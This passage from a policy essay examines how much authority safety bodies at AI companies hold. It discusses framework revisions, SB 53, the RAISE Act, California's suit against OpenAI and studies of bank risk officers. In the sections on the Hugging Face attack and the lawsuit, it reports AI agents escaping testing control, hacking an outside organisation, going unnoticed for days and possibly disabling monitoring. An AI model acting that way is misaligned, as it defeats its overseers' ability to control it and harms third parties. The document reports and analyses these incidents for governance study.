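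Small amendments can also reduce oversight. Before July 2026, all Anthropic staff with regular clearance were supposed to receive the full Risk Reports. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must give the unredacted text to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. The company gave sensible reasons, including its rapid growth and the need to protect very sensitive information, but fewer employees can now notice when a report leaves out something important.

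Anthropic also promises to hire an outsider about once a year to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could find that a chief executive had released a model without the officer's approval. But if the board had already removed the approval requirement, the reviewer would find no breach, because the release would have followed the procedures in force.

### Exceptions for what rivals do

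All three companies have left themselves room to do less if their competitors do less. Anthropic has widened this exception. According to GovAI, the first version of its policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to any rival that was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections.

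As GovAI explains, Anthropic used to start with strong future protections, which it could lower if rivals had weaker ones. Under the third version of its policy, it starts with weaker protections and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. As a result, the safety officer is now more often the one who has to argue for a change.

Conversely, Anthropic added a commitment to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protection if it is significantly better and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost. But Anthropic won't necessarily delay a release to do so.

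OpenAI's exception has stricter conditions, including that the company stays more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind was less specific in its February 2025 framework, warning that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than a set amount of computing power. New York's RAISE Act covers much the same companies. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but developers that don't sign it must show by other means that they comply with the AI Act.

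| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | European code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Write it, publish it and follow it | Write it, publish it and follow it | Write it, follow it and send it to the European Commission's AI Office; publish a summary where necessary |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
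| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against safety staff; an anonymous channel | No section of its own, so staff rely on general labour law | Lists protection from retaliation as a sign of a healthy risk culture |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | The AI Act's fines, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

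SB 53 requires a company to describe its internal governance and how it reviews risk assessments when deciding on a release. The company chooses these arrangements. If its framework gives the head of safety a veto, ignoring that veto is a violation, but the company can first change the framework to remove it.

SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a changed framework and its reasons for the change. A company could therefore change its head of safety's role from approving releases to advising on them, release a model against her advice the next day, and not tell the public about the change until the model had been on sale for four weeks. In the meantime, the law forbids the company from making materially false statements about its compliance with the framework. Anthropic's own rule is stricter and requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

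SB 53 therefore protects a safety body if a company breaks its published rules, but not if the company rewrites them. In Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's terms, the body's authority is still on loan, because the company can take it back. The law makes doing so more embarrassing by requiring the company to give a public reason.

Companies also have some control over which of their promises the law covers. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the document it wrote to comply with SB 53, and describes the policy as voluntary. The state could therefore use SB 53's main duty to enforce the officer's right to approve releases only if the compliance document includes or refers to that right. The ban on false statements might still apply if Anthropic misled the public about how it was following the policy.

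New York nearly went further. A bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A safety officer could then have told the chief executive that a release was illegal, though the ban wouldn't have given a safety body any powers. The ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor, but the final law does set up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

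The European code gives safety bodies the most support. Companies that sign it must make a board committee or another suitable independent body responsible for overseeing the most serious risks. They must also give the people who manage those risks enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company whose committee had no staff or access to test results would probably not comply. But the code doesn't specify which body must have the job or require that it have a veto, so a company could replace one committee with a weaker one and still comply.

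### What the Hugging Face attack showed about SB 53

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the July attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. The law's definitions probably explain this. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. Other incidents generally must involve a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack.

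In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had opposed before the bill became law, to models still in training or testing. A company that has just promised expensive new precautions has good reason to want its competitors to take them too, so the request may have been both sincere and commercially sensible.

OpenAI, though, wanted the definition of the new incidents to cover only conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would include the Hugging Face attack, but not a model breaking into OpenAI's own systems or switching off the company's monitoring.

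### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's company and the OpenAI Foundation, which the Safety and Security Committee belongs to. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. According to Bonta, OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.

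Bonta also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It isn't clear how serious most of those incidents were. He accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

The complaint's first page cites two broad state laws, not SB 53. One forbids unfair, unlawful and deceptive business practices, and the other covers public nuisances, meaning conditions that endanger or obstruct the public. Bonta also signed the 2025 agreement with OpenAI, which Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes as binding.

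The deception claim relies partly on OpenAI's commitments. Bonta says OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but broke its internal policies. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a broken promise, because the state can argue that the testing was dangerous regardless of what OpenAI said about it.

Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from those he calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is also seeking compensation for people and organisations that lost money, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

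The size of the penalties depends on how the court counts violations. A defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted 80 incidents once each, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled customers separately. A court order could matter more in the long run, because OpenAI would have to go back to court before dropping a safety practice that a judge had imposed.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. It cited the technical and independent reports it had published and its stronger safeguards. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes, so OpenAI has a point about being singled out, but those escapes don't show whether OpenAI told the truth about its own testing.

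If Bonta wins on deception, companies will have a stronger reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make vaguer ones. A lawyer could reasonably advise a company to write that it "aims to" consult its safety team, since a court would struggle to find that it had broken such a promise. SB 53 does little to prevent vague promises, because it sets the topics a framework must cover but leaves most of the content to the company.

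### Should a safety body's powers be permanent?

A company is most likely to withdraw a safety body's power when using that power would be expensive, which may also be when the public most needs it used. Making the power irrevocable would protect it from that pressure, but the company then couldn't withdraw it even if the body turned out to be incompetent or management filled the body with friends.

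The effect of letting a company abolish its safety body depends heavily on how good the body is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good body provides society with 10 units of benefit a year, and a bad one does 15 units of harm by blocking useful models or giving false assurance about dangerous ones. Suppose also that a company with the power to abolish the body would abolish a good one 40 per cent of the time, because of commercial pressure, and a bad one 70 per cent of the time.

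| Chance that the body is good | Value if its powers are permanent | Value if the company can abolish it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5 | 0.8 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 15 = 3.9 |
| 60% | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 15 = 1.8 |

With these numbers, permanent powers are better only if a body has more than about a 72 per cent chance of being good. It is hard to be that confident about bodies that are only a few years old and do much of their work in secret.

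Fixed rules can also discourage honesty. GovAI reports Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive protections or even a pause. If the company never admitted that a model had crossed the threshold, an officer's right to stop such models would be of little use, even if the company could not revoke it. GovAI still thought Anthropic could have made more firm commitments. For example, it suggested requiring board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of ability, which would add little burden.

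A company could also keep the right to change its rules but commit to a delay before weakening a safety body's powers. It might promise that changes that weaken those powers would take effect 90 days after publication, while changes that strengthen them would apply at once. Anthropic relaxed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. With a 90-day delay, the company would have had to meet the old standard or hold the model until 12 August.

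People would disagree about which changes count as a weakening. Anthropic, for example, had plausible scientific reasons for dropping its fixed safety margin in 2024. A company could let its safety body decide which changes count. A stubborn body could then delay a sensible reform by three months but couldn't prevent it.

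## Does the record fit the theory?

The theory of repeated delegation helps explain why AI companies weaken safety promises when they have more to lose from delay, but it explains few of the other changes in safety bodies' authority. In the best-documented cases, a body gained or lost authority because of an incident, a government or a rival, and its own record of clearances and holds made little visible difference. The record best fits the simpler models, in which a body's discretion depends on present conditions and not on credit built up over time.

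### The five predictions

If a safety body's influence depends on its own record, that influence should rise after clearances that turn out well and fall after holds that nobody can verify. This is untestable inside the companies, because they don't publish what their safety staff recommend. Where outsiders can follow a body's history, the prediction mostly fails. OpenAI's preparedness team finished its tests of GPT-4o in a week to keep the company's launch date, and under the theory the company should have rewarded that cooperation. There is no public sign that the team gained authority afterwards, and OpenAI moved the team's head to other work that year. The UK AI Security Institute had a strong record of finding weaknesses but still lost early access to Mythos 5.1.

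METR is the strongest example in favour of the theory. It twice agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was low, while criticising parts of Anthropic's argument. In October 2026, Anthropic set out terms for six METR staff to work inside the company. But OpenAI announced pilots with four evaluators a month later, so the Hugging Face attack in July probably mattered more than METR's record.

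The prediction that evidence protects a body's standing has some support. Developers quickly fixed many of the flaws that government testers could reproduce. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their agreements with CAISI, the US testing centre, after it helped break their safeguards, and three more companies signed up. A full test would also need a hold based on judgement alone, to see whether it damaged the body's standing more, but no such hold is public.

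The prediction that companies honour easy holds and resist burdensome ones has better support, at least in what they write. Anthropic relaxed its security standard eight days before the company first had to meet it, and later dropped its unconditional promise to pause because rivals might not pause too. It admitted that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. This still fits the theory, because a promise is already of little use to the safety body if everyone expects the company to break it in the next hard case.

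The delays of November 2026 seem to contradict the prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back their next models in a close race, when waiting could put them behind. But they may have come to take the danger more seriously, and so would have wanted to wait even without a safety body. If so, the delays are consistent with the theory, but they aren't evidence for or against a safety body's influence.

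The fourth prediction was that safety bodies at competing companies would gain and lose influence together if present conditions matter most, and diverge if history matters most. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks and found that the companies mostly moved in the same direction. In nine of twelve revisions, most changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. This was true of 30 of the 32 changes in OpenAI's April 2025 revision and 56 of the 60 in Anthropic's version 3.0 ten months later.

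Google DeepMind revised its framework between those two dates. It replaced the names of three councils with "appropriate governance function" and allowed itself to consider how much its models add to the risk already posed by competitors' models. OpenAI and Anthropic also strengthened their safety measures at about the same time in 2026, when both paused training and promised to admit embedded evaluators. This supports the models based on conditions. The clearest divergence is that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a written right to halt a release and Anthropic's trust doesn't, but that right comes from an agreement with California's attorney general.

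The last prediction, that influence eventually stops moving back and forth, is untestable so far. No safety body is known to have reached full discretion, in which the company accepts every hold. None that still exists is known to have lost all influence either. Li and colleagues prove that their agent never loses everything if

B/b < (1 − δp)/(1 − δ).

Here B and b are the payoffs from one's own and the other side's favourite project, p is the chance that the principal's favourite is available, and δ is the weight on the next decision. With the earlier example's values of 2, 1 and 0.4, the condition holds whenever δ is above 0.625. When it does, an unlucky agent ends up with a principal who accepts only the proposals she likes. The nearest equivalent for a safety body is a company that welcomes its clearances and ignores its holds. A body in that position would probably stop asking for holds,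 so outsiders couldn't easily tell it from a strong one.

Lipnowski and Ramos's prediction of a long-run decline will also take more time to test. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has lost some of its ties to the board, which fits their prediction, but the Safety and Security Committee has mostly gained authority since 2024.

### Do scores of companies' frameworks measure authority?

Zhu's figures measure what companies write, which tests the theory less directly than measuring how much safety bodies control. A change in wording can alter a body's formal authority without showing whether executives listen to the body.

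Across the twelve revisions, 75 per cent of the material changes to existing commitments were weakenings, including commitments that companies moved to another document. This figure excludes the 173 new commitments that companies added. If those count as changes too, weakenings were a little under half of the total.

Zhu mainly asked whether a reader could learn about the changes from the company's own explanation. Across the eight revisions that came with an explanation, 64 per cent of the material changes could not be fully identified from it. For commitments about governance, such as who oversees a decision, the figure was 78 per cent, the highest of nine categories. Changes to a safety body's formal powers are therefore among the easiest to miss. If an explanation gets credit for naming the general area of a change, the overall figure falls to 30 per cent. Claude models did the first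 round of coding and the reliability checks, and their coding often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. No other person coded the changes independently.

In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the research group SaferAI scored twelve companies on 65 criteria at a single point in time. The totals ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for having an executive risk officer, while the median company scored zero. That score is based on version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and doesn't depend on whether the officer has ever refused a release. SaferAI warns that companies may not keep their written promises, as when xAI released Grok 4 without a model card.

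There is less evidence on whether companies keep their promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found uneven compliance with earlier voluntary commitments. Companies did best on measures such as watermarking, which helps people identify AI-generated content, and worst on securing model weights. This fits the prediction about costs, since strong security is probably much more expensive than a watermark. But watermarking is weak evidence of a safety body's influence, because a company can do it without consulting one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that there are no standardised external audits of whether companies follow their frameworks. Nobody has published a measure of safety bodies' real authority over time.

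### What else could explain the record?

If history matters, we would expect a company to treat two safety bodies differently when their records differ, even if both face the same rivals, laws and dangers. The main alternative explanations each predict a different pattern.

| Explanation | Pattern that would set it apart | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | All of a company's safety bodies lose authority when rivals catch up and regain it when the company pulls ahead | Three companies made exceptions for what rivals do, but OpenAI and Anthropic delayed models in a close race |
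| Incidents | Bodies gain authority soon after an accident, even if they did nothing to prevent it, and lose it as memories fade | OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack and promised inside access within two months; it is too early to see any fading |
| Law | Authority changes when a legal duty begins, and only at the companies it covers | State officials strengthened OpenAI's committee, but companies kept weakening their frameworks after California's SB 53 took effect |
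| Greater dangers | Bodies gain the most say over the most dangerous abilities, with or without an accident or a close rival | Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for its hacking ability, but had dropped its promise to pause two months earlier |
| Public relations | Companies announce new bodies when criticism is loud, then give them little staff, information or power | OpenAI announced its committee within weeks of the Superalignment team's collapse, but gave it more power and independence that September |

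Competition best explains the weaker promises, partly because Anthropic gave it as the reason. Incidents and greater dangers seem to explain most of the holds and the wider access for evaluators. These two causes are hard to separate in the summer of 2026, because the Hugging Face attack was both an accident and a demonstration of what the models could do. The restriction of Mythos Preview is more useful evidence, since it came three months before the attack and followed from the model's abilities.

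SB 53 doesn't seem to have made much difference to how often changes to existing commitments weakened them. In Zhu's data, 78 per cent of these changes weakened a commitment before the law took effect and 72 per cent did afterwards, a small drop given how few revisions there were. The law may still have prevented worse changes.

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) found that mentions of safety on OpenAI's website rose fivefold in 2023–2024. This could have been public relations, but OpenAI also created new safety bodies in those years and had more to write about. A better test would compare what a safety body can do in private with what the company says about it in public.

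Some of these explanations are compatible with the theory. A rival's launch gives a developer more to lose from a hold, and an incident can make an adviser's approval more valuable. Alonso and Matouschek's model can accommodate both, so it is useful for organising the evidence but hard to disprove. The version in which bodies earn influence through their track records is easier to test, but it fits the evidence less well.

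### Where the models fit badly

A company rarely learns whether a hold was right, whereas the principal in Alonso and Matouschek's model always does. The best reply to this mismatch is that the principal in Li and colleagues' model never learns. *Reputation in Relational Contracting* describes a case even closer to the company's, in which only projects that go ahead produce a public success or failure, such as a news story that other outlets can check. The reply is adequate, but it depends on the weaker of the two theories, the one in which reputation matters.

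Most of the models also have a single principal, whereas a safety body may deal with a chief executive, a board, a state official and a foreign government. One could treat the person able to overrule the body as the principal, and count everyone else's reactions as possible losses from overruling it. A company that would gain 10 by overruling a hold and lose a relationship worth 6 would overrule it. If overruling the hold also brought a 20 per cent chance of a lawsuit costing 30, the expected loss would rise to 12 and the company would honour the hold. This describes the position of OpenAI's committee quite well. But the chance of a lawsuit is an input to the model, so the model couldn't have been used to predict that two attorneys general would get involved, or that the White House would ask American companies to put the British institute second.

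Employees who leave can't be rewarded with future influence, but Alonso and Matouschek's model allows for turnover as long as newcomers know how the company treated their predecessors. That assumption fits OpenAI, where everyone on the safety staff knows about the dismissals of October 2026. If the remaining staff now share less information, they are punishing the company much as the model predicts.

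The theory assumes one long-lived principal, which is more realistic on the company's side than it first seems. Sam Altman has run OpenAI for the whole period except a few days in 2023, and Dario Amodei still runs Anthropic. A change of chief executive would be harder to fit to the theory, because a successor may not feel bound by old promises.

The hardest objection is that a company may create a safety body mainly to reassure outsiders. Such a company doesn't need the body's information, so it has no reason to trade influence for advice. One reply is that reassuring outsiders is also useful to the company, and that they stop being reassured if they see it ignore the body. This gives the company a reason to listen to an evaluator that can publish. It has much less reason to listen to a body that works in secret, because outsiders can't see when it ignores that body's advice.

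### Risk officers in banks

Banks have had similar doubts about their risk officers for decades, and researchers have much better data on them. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether strong risk management makes banks safer or whether banks appoint risk managers "without giving them any real powers". They studied 72 large listed US bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which held 78 per cent of the industry's assets at the end of 2007.

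For each bank and year they combined six facts into one index:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had financial experience
- whether that committee met more often than average

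The study measured tail risk, a bank's average share-price loss on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. Between 1995 and 2010 this averaged 4.7 per cent. Within the same bank over time, a rise of one standard deviation in the index went with 13 per cent lower tail risk the next year. For an average bank, that means a loss of about 4.1 per cent on those days instead of 4.7. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns in 2007 and 2008.

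A cautious bank might choose both a strong risk officer and safe investments, in which case the officer wouldn't be the cause of the bank's lower risk. To reduce this problem, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000. The link with lower risk remained, though they still thought that changes in banks' appetite for risk explained part of it. They also couldn't attribute the effect to a single power, because neither the officer's relative pay nor the board committee's quality had a statistically significant effect on its own when they compared each bank with itself over time.

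They also found that banks with heavy losses in the Russian crisis of 1998 didn't strengthen their controls more than other banks did. If AI companies behave the same way, an accident at one company may raise standards across the industry without raising them most at that company.

Having a risk officer doesn't seem to be enough. By 2008 every bank in the sample had one, but in 2009 fewer than half had that officer among their five highest-paid people. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin, 2017) reports evidence that the post made some banks take more risk. Kim Pernell, the study's lead author, told the University of Toronto that among the 157 largest US banks, those with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest derivatives. The officers wanted to maximise returns for a given level of risk, and other managers may have policed themselves less because that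 was now someone else's job. A product team at an AI company could likewise become less careful once a safety body starts checking its models.

The two findings are compatible, because Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much standing the officer and the committee had, while Pernell and her colleagues looked at whether the post existed. Who the officer reports to may also matter. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied up to 372 US banks and found that those whose risk officer reported directly to the board did better in the crisis.

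These studies can't be repeated on AI companies yet, because there are only a few such companies and they have no measure like a share price that falls when catastrophic risk rises. Still, the banking evidence suggests that a safety body needs its own standing and direct access to the board. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer has plenty of standing as a co-founder, but he makes his main decisions jointly with the chief executive and normally reports them to the board only afterwards.
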